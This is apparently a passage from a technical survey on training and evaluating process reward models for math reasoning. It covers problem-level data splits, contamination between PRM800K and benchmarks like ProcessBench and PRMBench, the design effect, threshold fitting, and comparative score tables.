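Splitting by whole solutions prevents this, but a subtler leak remains because solutions to the same problem can end up in both the training and test sets. Most attempts at the fraction problem contain the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and end in 14 or one of a few common wrong answers. A model that has trained on five of them can often judge a sixth from its last line, without checking any algebra. PRM800K has about six solutions per problem. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the solutions to training, the chance that the other five solutions to a test problem are all left out of the training set is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so almost every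 test problem would also be a training problem.

The same leak makes a development set useless for detecting overfitting. As the model memorises answers, its loss on the development set keeps falling, so the developer sees no reason to stop training.

Removing duplicate solutions doesn't prevent overlap between splits either. Gan and colleagues removed repeated solutions from PRM800K but kept different solutions that begin with the same steps. This is reasonable within a training set, but randomly splitting those solutions would put identical opening steps on both sides of the split. Preference pairs need the same care, because all the pairs from one search tree involve the same problem and many share a prefix.

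The test problems must also be kept out of the generator's training data. Uesato and colleagues trained their generator to imitate the reference solutions in GSM8K's training portion, then had people label its attempts at some of those same problems. A generator may write differently on problems it was trained on than on new ones, so testing whether the PRM remains accurate despite that difference requires problems that neither model has seen.

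### What many labels on one problem are worth

Labels from one problem tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of labels from different problems. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household. They measure it with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per problem and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same problem. If ρ is 0, labels from the same problem are no more alike than labels from different problems, and if ρ is 1, they are always identical. Dividing the total number of labels by D gives the number of independent labels that would estimate an average equally well.

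PRM800K has 800,000 labels on 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, D is 1 + 66 × 0.1 = 7.6, so the 800,000 labels are equivalent to roughly 105,000 independent ones. The table shows how this number changes with ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 800,000 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 | 345,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 105,000 |
| 0.3 | 20.8 | 38,000 |

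Adding more labels to the same problems soon adds little. At a ρ of 0.1, doubling the number of labels per problem raises the equivalent number only from 105,000 to 112,000, and its limit is 12,000/0.1 = 120,000 however many labels are added. Doubling the number of problems instead would raise it to about 210,000.

The formula applies to averages, such as a PRM's accuracy on a test set, and assumes that every problem has the same number of labels. It is only a rough guide for training, because a model can learn something from a correct and a flawed solution to the same problem that it can't learn from solutions to two unrelated problems. Preference pairs are based on this idea.

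### A small design: GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. These solutions cover only 530 problems, at about three solutions each, out of the 7,118 GSM8K problems in their training set.

Their labelled development set is much smaller, with 162 solutions and 913 steps. At three solutions per problem, that is about 54 problems. The team labelled only problems that the generator got wrong by majority vote. The generator failed on 22.3% of test problems, and the same rate on the 256 held-out problems would give 57, which is close to the estimated 54.

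The team labelled the development solutions more carefully than the training solutions. Every development solution had two annotators, compared with only a fifth of the training solutions, and the researchers settled the remaining disagreements themselves. This was sensible because a bad development label can affect every choice a developer makes, while a bad training label is one among thousands.

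The small development set can reliably detect only large differences. On its 913 steps, the team found that their outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77%. If the steps were independent, the standard error of the 85% would be 1.2 points. With 17 steps per problem and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between steps in the same problem, the design effect is 2.6 and the standard error is 1.9 points. The eight-point gap is probably still larger than sampling error would explain, but a gap of two or three points would not be.

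The same paper reports that the team trained generators by reinforcement learning for five rounds and kept the best of the five by final-answer error on the test set, not the development set. If all five were equally good and made independent errors on the 1,319 test problems, the one with the lowest measured error would look about one percentage point better than it really was. In fact the five resembled each other, so the bias was probably smaller, but it still matters for close comparisons. With a PRM to rank its solutions, the generator had an error rate of 14.1% before reinforcement learning and 12.9% after it, and some of that 1.2-point improvement may come from the selection.

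### A large design: MATH

The MATH dataset has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As their project grew, Lightman and colleagues had to collect labels on several solutions to each training problem, and they worried that the PRM would overfit to so few problems. They therefore moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing. These 500 have about the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the full test set, and other researchers now use them widely under the name MATH-500.

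The gain can be estimated from the design effect. If the 800,000 labels were spread over 7,500 problems, or 107 per problem, they would be equivalent to about 69,000 independent labels at a ρ of 0.1. Spreading them over 12,000 problems raises this by half, to 105,000.

The smaller test set made the results less precise. Their PRM's result of 78.2% on 500 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 points on the original 5,000. In many later comparisons on MATH-500, the PRMs differ by less than 3.6 points. For example, the 1.8-point advantage that Luo and colleagues found for their Monte Carlo labels over PRM800K is a difference of nine problems. Two PRMs that choose among the same solutions tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the uncertainty in the difference is smaller than these margins suggest, but nine problems is still a small difference.

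Moving the test problems put most of MATH's official test set into PRM800K's training data. A developer who trains on PRM800K and tests on the official set without knowing this will get an inflated score.

### How many different problems are enough

Lightman and colleagues did not determine how many distinct training problems a PRM needs or how quickly it overfits to them. In their simulation, they trained small reward models on between one and 200 solutions per problem, and performance kept improving over most of that range. This suggests that extra solutions to the same problems remain useful even when each problem already has many.

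Several later experiments varied the amount of training data, but none separates the effect of more problems from the effect of more labels. She et al. trained a generative PRM whose average first-error F1 on ProcessBench was 52.6 with 12,800 samples, about 58 with 64,000 and 65.2 with 285,000, so it was still improving at the largest size. Khalifa et al. saw a clear improvement when they increased their training data from 1,000 to 65,000 written checks.

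More data doesn't always help. Pala and colleagues increased their training set from 400,000 to 550,000 samples by adding solutions from Mistral-7B, a fairly weak generator, and their average F1 fell from 69.5 to 68.75. Results on two other tests also fell slightly. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025), a PRM trained on 40,000 examples, selected because a model was uncertain about them, did better on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled ones. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), further training on 256,000 samples that a PRM had been uncertain about gave better ProcessBench results than training on the same number drawn at random from the whole collection. The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of how useful a training set is. The design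 effect suggests that a developer with a fixed number of labels should spread them over as many problems as possible, with a few varied solutions to each.

### When to stop training

As a model trains, its loss on the training set usually keeps falling. Its loss on the development set falls at first, while the model learns rules that also work on new problems, and then rises as the model starts to memorise. Early stopping means keeping the version from around the point where the development loss is lowest.

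Uesato and colleagues stopped training their generator as soon as the development loss began to rise. That happened after 70 updates of 256 examples each, or about two and a half passes over the training set.

Their PRM needed more care because it had only 1,560 labelled solutions to train on. They started it from the weights of their outcome reward model, which had already learned much of the task from 96 solutions to each problem. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the generator's. The development loss fluctuated, so they let training run and took the version with the lowest loss in the first 2,000 updates. If they kept the batch size of 256, 2,000 updates amount to more than 300 passes over the data, so the development set was an important safeguard against overfitting.

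Development loss fluctuates, so its lowest value is partly luck and makes the model look better than it is. This does little harm when developers only use the loss to choose a version, but they shouldn't report that value as the model's performance.

Lightman and colleagues instead trained every PRM for two passes over the data. On their smaller datasets, two passes gave better results than one, and a few more made no noticeable difference. The benefit of the second pass shrank as the dataset grew, but they kept it for consistency. Gan and colleagues also trained for two passes over their step-labelled data. A fixed number of passes is easy to reproduce, and it can't overfit to a development set because it isn't chosen using one. It is safest with a large dataset, where each example has little influence and two passes leave little opportunity to memorise it.

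### Tuning the other settings

Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates were important for stable training. They attribute this to how much classifying steps differs from predicting the next word, which is what a language model has learned to do. Large early updates could destroy abilities that the PRM needs.

They chose settings such as the learning rate by training trial models on roughly the first tenth of PRM800K. This saves computing time, but the first tenth may not resemble the rest. They collected the dataset in two phases, the first of which makes up about 5% of it. If "first" refers to the order of collection, about half of their tuning data came from that phase.

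| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

The phases differ so much because in phase 1 the labellers judged several alternatives for each step and continued from a good one, while in phase 2 they mostly saw complete solutions with wrong answers. A learning rate that works on one mixture will probably work on the other, but a score threshold might not. A random tenth of the problems would have been a safer sample.

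The same figures show a problem with using held-out PRM800K solutions for development. These solutions are mostly wrong, and an earlier PRM rated them highly. A generator's ordinary output contains more correct solutions and more obvious mistakes, so developers who want to know how a PRM will handle it need fresh, unselected solutions to their development problems.

Lightman and colleagues ran into instability when they repeatedly retrained their small selecting model, and the cause remains unknown. It may be a feedback loop, in which the model's mistakes determine which solutions it trains on next and so lead to new mistakes, but they did not test this. A fixed set of development problems with randomly sampled solutions would at least let a developer notice when a round of retraining has made the model worse.

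### How test problems get into training data

ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. PRM800K's training set includes 4,500 of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set. If ProcessBench's MATH problems are a random sample of that test set, about 90% of them also appear in PRM800K. Training a PRM on all of PRM800K would therefore expose it to labelled solutions to most of those problems, but not to the solutions in ProcessBench, which came from other generators.

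Developers have removed this overlap in two ways. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, trained their own PRM on PRM800K after deleting every sample whose problem also appears in the benchmark. Pisano and Navigli deleted every problem that came from MATH's test set. This second filter is simpler and safer, because it doesn't depend on matching problems and also protects any other benchmark that draws on the same test set. However, it removes 4,500 of PRM800K's 12,000 problems, while Zheng and colleagues' filter removes at most 1,000, because the MATH part of ProcessBench contains 1,000 solutions.

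Keeping MATH-500 out of training doesn't solve this problem, because most of ProcessBench's MATH problems presumably come from the other 4,500 problems in the MATH test set. Gan and colleagues point out that MATH-500 is separate from PRM800K by construction. Results on those 500 problems are therefore trustworthy.

*PRMBench* (2025) takes solutions from PRM800K and alters correct steps to introduce errors. If a PRM was trained on PRM800K, its training data may include the original version of a test solution, with a label on every step. The PRM might then flag an altered step because it differs from the original, without detecting the mistake itself. Pisano and Navigli therefore excluded every model trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison.

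Other researchers include such models, and their results are hard to interpret. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, PURE-PRM-7B, a PRM trained on PRM800K, scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, while the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released scored 73.5. On PRMBench the two were almost level, at 65.3 and 65.5. Overlap with the training data could explain why the gap nearly disappeared on PRMBench, but so could the benchmark's artificial errors, which may favour different abilities. Training on PRM800K doesn't guarantee a high PRMBench score, since an older model trained on it, Llemma-PRM800k-7B, got only 52.0 in *PRMBench*'s own results.

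The same caution applies to the PRMBench scores of Pala and colleagues' PathFinder-PRM, because most of the model's training data came from PRM800K. Comparisons between versions of the model trained on the same data are fair, but comparisons with PRMs trained on other data may not be.

Even if a developer carefully filters new training data, a PRM can still retain what its starting model learned from test problems. Pisano and Navigli trained one of their PRMs starting from a PRM released by Zhang and colleagues, whose training data is not public.

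### Looking for copies and near-copies

Checking for exact copies finds only the most obvious duplicates. The same problem might contain "2/5" in one dataset and "\frac{2}{5}" in another. A program should therefore remove formatting and punctuation and convert the text to lowercase before comparing problems.

It can then look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A long run that appears in two problems, such as "7 less than 3 times the numerator", suggests that one is a copy of the other. Short runs, such as "what is the numerator", appear in many unrelated problems, but searching only for long runs misses copies with small changes.

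Lightman and colleagues used this method on MathMix, 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text that they trained their models on before training them on step labels. They removed the typesetting code and searched for n-grams shared with MATH's test problems, but they don't strongly guarantee that they found every copy.

The method misses rephrased problems. For example, "Triple the top of a fraction and subtract 7 to get the bottom" describes the same relationship as the original wording but shares hardly any run of words with it. A developer can find some rephrased problems by converting every problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and having a person or a language model inspect the closest pairs. Comparing final answers helps narrow the search, because a true copy has the same answer.

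Developers have to decide whether near-copies with different numbers can appear on both sides of the split. Replacing 2/5 with 3/8 changes the answer, so knowing the original answer no longer helps, but the solution method is the same. Keeping both versions on the same side is safer if the developer wants to measure how well the PRM handles unfamiliar problems.

Removing test problems from the training data before generating solutions avoids wasting computing time on solutions that would later be thrown away. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, which presents the model ActPRM, removed its test benchmarks' problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection of math problems, before sampling more than a million solutions.

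### What nobody can rule out

Filtering works only on data that the developer can inspect. Most PRMs start from a language model that another organisation trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. MATH has been public since 2021, and people discuss its problems online, often in their own words. Some of those discussions are almost certainly in the models' pretraining data.

Lightman and colleagues give several reasons to think that contamination did not affect their conclusions much. They saw no clear signs of memorised solutions when they read the generator's output. Their PRM often picked correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few per cent of the time, which would be odd if the generator had memorised the answers. They also got similar results on exam questions published after the pretraining data was collected. They expect any contamination to help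 all their methods about equally, so comparisons between them should still hold.

The last argument is convincing for their own experiments, where the PRM and the outcome reward model started from the same base model. It is weaker for comparing PRMs with different base models, because one base model's training data may contain far more of the test problems than the other's.

The effect of contamination on a PRM also depends on the test. A model that remembers that the fraction problem's answer is 14 has a large advantage in choosing among finished solutions, since it can look for that number. Remembering the answer helps less in finding the first error, because it shows only that a solution went wrong, not where. But ProcessBench's error labels have been online since 2024, so a newer base model could have seen those too.

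### Thresholds are fitted parameters

A PRM that scores each step needs a threshold to identify the first error. If the first two steps of a solution are correct and score 0.9 and 0.6, and the third is wrong and scores 0.4, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 finds the error. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the second step, which is correct, and one of 0.3 would miss the error. When a developer tries several thresholds and keeps the best, the threshold is learned from data, just like the model's weights. The problems used to choose it are therefore development problems, even if they come from a benchmark's test set.

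Researchers choose the threshold in different ways on ProcessBench. Gan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which requires no fitting and makes sense for a score meant to be a probability. Zheng and colleagues tested two PRMs from Skywork that output a score for each step. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the benchmark's GSM8K subset and applied it to all four subsets. Lee, Hong and Lee chose the best threshold on each test set separately, so all of their results come from data that was also used to choose the threshold.

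Tuning the threshold on GSM8K leaves the other three subsets untouched, but a threshold that suits easy problems may not suit hard ones. Pisano and Navigli report both components of the F1 score for the larger Skywork PRM. It accepted 82.9% of the correct solutions and located 61.8% of the first errors on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% and 17.9% on OlympiadBench. The model flagged about two-thirds of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so the threshold was probably too strict for those problems. A strict threshold also makes it harder to locate errors, because the model often flags a correct step before it reaches the first mistake. Some of the model's poor result on hard problems may therefore come from the threshold rather than from its step scores.

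Developers sometimes choose the rule for judging steps as well as the threshold. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduced temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), which trains a reward model on comparisons of whole responses and adds loss terms that make the score at every token predict the final score. He considered several rules for judging a step. One subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. The others first convert the scores to values between 0 and 1, then take their difference or ratio. For each model, he chose the combination of rule and threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset.

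Including that subset in the reported average affects the ranking. The table compares TCRM with two implicit PRMs trained on outcome labels, one of which works without its reference model. All three are built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | GSM8K, used for tuning | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCRM | 68.9 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
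| Implicit PRM | 72.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| Implicit PRM without reference model | 57.7 | 37.8 | 42.8 |

TCRM has the highest average over all four subsets, but one of them was used for tuning. Averaging only the other three gives a cleaner comparison. On those three, the implicit PRM without a reference model is 0.9 points ahead of TCRM, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. TCRM's lead over the ordinary implicit PRM grows from 1.7 to 3.3 points.

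### Widening the groups

Splitting the data by problem tests a PRM on new problems of a familiar kind, but to test it on an unfamiliar kind, developers have to hold out a whole category. Pisano and Navigli did both with their planning problems. They kept one of their eleven domains, Rooms, out of training and divided the data from the other ten into 85% for training, 5% for development and 10% for testing.

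They trained four PRMs on mixtures that included the planning data. Two of them scored much lower on the held-out domain than on the ordinary test set, with F1 falling from 90.8 to 80.7 and from 94.5 to 79.1. The other two scored about the same on both. The ordinary test set alone would not have revealed the weakness of the first two, so a developer who expects to use a PRM on new kinds of problems should also hold out at least one category.

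### A protocol for splitting the data

The following procedure applies these lessons to training on PRM800K and testing on MATH-500 and ProcessBench. With other datasets, only the numbers change.

1. **Group the problems.** Give every problem an identifier, and put copies, rephrasings and versions with different numbers into one group. From here on, move only whole groups.
2. **Remove the test problems.** Delete all 4,500 problems that came from MATH's test set, which leaves about 7,500. Search the rest for near-copies of problems in either benchmark, and delete those groups too.
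3. **Set aside a development set.** Choose about 500 of the remaining problems at random, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the rest. The other 7,000 are for training. If labels are spread evenly, they come with about 470,000 step labels.
4. **Keep everything on its own side.** Solutions, search trees and preference pairs go wherever their problem goes. If the generator needs training, use only the training problems.
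5. **Collect fresh development solutions.** Sample them from the generator without selecting for difficulty, and have at least two people label each one. With one solution per problem, 250 of them flawed, the standard error of an error-finding accuracy near 60% is about three points.
6. **Make every choice on the development set.** This includes the learning rate, the number of passes, the way to combine step scores and the threshold. Keep a record of how many options you tried, because the best of fifty is luckier than the best of five.
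7. **Freeze the model and test it once.** If the result leads to a change in the model, the test set has become a development set, and the next measurement needs new problems.
8. **Calculate the uncertainty by problem.** Draw a random sample of test problems with replacement, as many as there are in the test set, and recompute the score with all of their solutions. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the scores shows the uncertainty without any need to guess ρ.
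9. **Report what the split can't cover.** Name the base model and the date of its training data, if known, and list any benchmark that shares problems with the training set. Leave out PRMBench, or mark its result as contaminated, since its solutions come from PRM800K.

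## Testing whether the model finds the first error

The most direct way to test a PRM is to give it a problem with a complete solution and check whether it finds the first wrong step, or finds no error if every step is correct. For the flawed fraction solution, the correct answer is step 3. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below the threshold, if there is one. Researchers can also prompt general-purpose language models to give the number of the first wrong step, then compare them with trained PRMs.

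### Why only the first error counts

One problem in Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench benchmark asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model correctly replaced 568° with 208° in its second step. In the third, it used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two cosines have opposite signs, and got cos(−28°). The fourth step correctly rewrote this as cos 28°, but the angle was already wrong. The correct n is 152.

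Experts could disagree about whether the fourth step is correct, as with step 4 of the flawed fraction solution, so ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error. The drawback is that later scores don't count. Near misses also get no credit, so a PRM that flags the second step of the cosine solution does no better than one that marks every step correct.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

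Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. The team selected 3,400 of these, with 200 right and 200 wrong final answers for GSM8K, and 500 right and 500 wrong for each of the other three sets.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which redid the paragraphing, altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed.

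The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam first. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. The annotators looked for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing conditions or justifications.

Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it. The team kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, which excluded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the flawed solutions the team kept, the first three experts agreed on only 67% of those from GSM8K and 48% of those from Omni-MATH.

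Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems. An error that experts disagree about is probably hard for a PRM to find too, so ProcessBench scores may be too optimistic. Suppose a PRM finds 60% of the first errors in the remaining solutions but would find only 40% in the discarded ones. Its accuracy on all the solutions would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%.

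### Calculating first-error F1

The main score combines a, the accuracy on flawed solutions, with b, the accuracy on correct ones. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K that located the first error in 53.1% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 95.3% of the correct ones. Its first-error F1 is:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b) = (2 × 53.1 × 95.3)/(53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2

First-error F1 differs from the usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A PRM that passes everything has a = 0, so its first-error F1 is zero however many correct solutions it passes. Its ordinary accuracy on GSM8K would still be about 48%, because 193 of the 400 solutions are correct. The table compares that PRM with two prompted language models that come close to the extremes.

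| Model | Flawed solutions, error located | Correct solutions passed | Ordinary accuracy | First-error F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 73.5% | 68.2 |
| Any model that passes everything | 0% | 100% | 48.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.7% | 100% | 52.3% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.5% | 7.8% | 25.8% | 13.1 |

Two PRMs with similar F1 scores can behave differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to stop PRMs from accepting wrong steps. On OlympiadBench, two rounds of this training raised the share of first errors the PRM located from 54.6% to 58.9%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 85.5% to 75.5%. F1 barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.1. A developer who uses the PRM to catch mistakes might prefer the stricter version, so both accuracies are worth reporting.

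### How large a difference has to be

The GSM8K part of ProcessBench has 207 flawed and 193 correct solutions, so its scores are imprecise. For the PRM trained on PRM800K, the standard errors of the two accuracies are:

- Flawed solutions: √(0.531 × 0.469/207) = 3.5 percentage points
- Correct solutions: √(0.953 × 0.047/193) = 1.5 percentage points

The lower accuracy has more influence on a harmonic mean. Here, one extra point on flawed solutions raises F1 by 2b²/(a + b)² = 0.82 points, while one extra point on correct solutions raises it by only 2a²/(a + b)² = 0.26. The standard error of the F1 is therefore:

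√[(0.82 × 3.5)² + (0.26 × 1.5)²] = 2.9 points

The 95% margin of error is nearly six points in each direction, so a lead of two or three points on this subset is weak evidence that one PRM is better. The average over all four subsets is more precise because it covers 3,400 solutions, and the same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. This calculation assumes that the solutions are independent, so the true standard error is somewhat higher if several solutions are for the same problem. Comparing two PRMs solution by solution gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but few papers publish the results needed for this.

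### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives average first-error F1 on ProcessBench. The GPRM and SPRM results come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) and *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Year | Type | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 2024 | PRM | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 2024 | PRM | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2024 | PRM | 42.1 |
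| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 2024 | PRM | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Prompted judge | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | 2024 | Prompted judge | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Prompted judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | PRM | 78.3 |
| SPRM, 4B | 2026 | PRM | 60.0 |
| RSP, 4B | 2026 | PRM | 65.8 |
| GPRM, 4B | 2026 | PRM | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 2026 | PRM | 75.8 |

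Most of the improvement in PRMs came between the first open models of 2024 and the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs, which the Alibaba team released in 2025. The 2026 models are notable mainly for their size or for needing fewer labels. RSP, the break-and-repair model from Gan and colleagues, uses a fifth of PRM800K's labels.

SPRM uses no step labels. Bao and colleagues first train a small model to predict from a whole solution whether its final answer is right. They then estimate how much each step contributed to that prediction, and train the PRM to predict whether the contribution was positive. A second training signal is how often other solutions with similar steps succeeded. Without this second signal, F1 falls from 60.0 to 55.4. A PRM with the same base model, trained to predict the final-answer label for every step, scores 35.5.

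Before GPRM judges a step, it reads the whole solution, including the later steps, along with its own judgments of the earlier ones. It then writes an analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it helps solve the original problem, and whether it is valid in itself. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the model flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute much of this drop to exploratory steps that look like errors until the generator uses them.

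The GPRM paper reports a lead of 5.4 points over R-PRM, an earlier PRM that writes out its checks. But GPRM's best score is below that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and below the 80.5 that the GenPRM paper reports for GenPRM when it averages eight checks per step. GPRM beats the single-check GenPRM score listed in the GPRM paper by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Results for the same model also vary from paper to paper. When Bao and colleagues retested Skywork-PRM-7B, they got 37.3 instead of 42.1. That difference is larger than many reported improvements, and part of it may come from the choice of threshold.

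A prompted judge's score depends heavily on how many responses it gives to each solution. Zheng and colleagues ran the open-weight judges eight times on each solution and took a majority vote. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 with voting, but averaged only 49.1 when they used its single most probable response. o1-mini scored 87.9 with one response per solution.

No PRM in the table comes within nine points of o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. Papers from November 2026 still list o1-mini as the best prompted judge on ProcessBench, so the table probably understates the lead of current reasoning models over PRMs. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested newer judges on about 200 other records. On individual steps, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.7 and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 69.4. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the defects. These scores aren't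 comparable with the ones in the table, but they show how much strong judges differ.

### PRMBench and introduced errors

Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* classifies errors by type, which is possible because its errors are deliberate. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories.

| Group | Category | The flaw |
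| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts an established fact |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence |
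| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtle change to a true statement |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None: the item is a different correct solution |

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. Up to 8% of the items may therefore have a faulty label.

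The benchmark's score, PRMScore, is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and caught 58.2% of the wrong ones. About 157 of every 1,000 steps are wrong, so GPT-4o flags as wrong about 91 steps that are wrong and 144 that are correct. Only 39% of its flags are right, and its F1 is 46.6 for wrong steps and 86.9 for correct ones. With equal weights, the average is 66.8, which matches the published score.

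A model that marks every step correct gets zero on first-error F1 but about 46 on this score, which gives equal weight to its F1 for wrong steps (zero) and for correct steps (about 91). Math-Shepherd's 47.0 is therefore very poor, only about one point higher.

The best models in the original tests, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the items. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on a sample of 450. GPRM has since scored 74.6.

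PRMBench's simplicity group penalizes PRMs for accepting steps that are true but unnecessary, which most PRMs never learned to reject. Suppose a solution to the fraction problem restates 5x = 6x − 14 as 6x − 14 = 5x. A PRM trained on correctness should accept the new line, but PRMBench counts accepting it as a mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 71.0 on soundness and 52.1 on simplicity. The soundness score is the relevant one for developers who care only about correctness.

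### Natural and introduced errors

Introducing errors takes little effort and lets developers include flaws that generators rarely produce. Each of the eight PRMBench categories that contain flaws has 750 to 758 items. Developers also know the location of each error from the start.

But the results can look unnatural. In one PRMBench item, GPT-4o uses a formula for the sum of two sines where the problem needs their product. The solution then abandons the formula and ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A PRM could learn to recognise that kind of remark without checking any mathematics. Natural errors become dated because they reflect the models that generated them, and those in ProcessBench come from models that are now at least two years old.

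GPRM may have benefited from the way PRMBench introduces errors. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues built GPRM's first training set by inserting errors of chosen types into correct solutions, much as PRMBench does. They took harder examples from PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. GPRM leads R-PRM by 7.8 points on PRMBench and by 5.4 on ProcessBench.

The two benchmarks can also rank PRMs differently. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is 31 points ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B on ProcessBench, but they are almost level in *PRMBench*'s main results, at 65.5 and 65.1. The Skywork score is uncertain, though, because another table in the same paper gives 36.2, and Bao and colleagues got 43.3. When it scored 36.2, the Skywork model rejected 70% of the correct steps, which suggests the threshold was far too strict.

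### Proofs and other harder tests

Only about 10% of ProcessBench's problems are open-ended, meaning that the answer is a proof or an explanation instead of a number or formula. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues report that 78.5% of the problems in their own benchmark are open-ended. They took 80 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions.

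The marking is strict, so a step counts as wrong if it follows from an earlier mistake or relies on a result without justifying it. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were identical but showed only that they were equal at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, prompted to act as a judge, marked the step correct.

The table compares first-error F1 on the two benchmarks. GPT-5 has no ProcessBench score in these papers.

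| Model | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | – | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 was scored on only 200 solutions, so its score has a standard error of at least three points, but it leads the best PRM by 32 points. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as much worse than random guessing, which they say would score 50. That is too harsh, because solutions average about nine steps and a random guess would rarely pick the right step.

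Two of the prompted models did worse than the Qwen PRMs, so prompting alone doesn't make a model a good judge. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. More reasoning helped the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, whose balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many short responses barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

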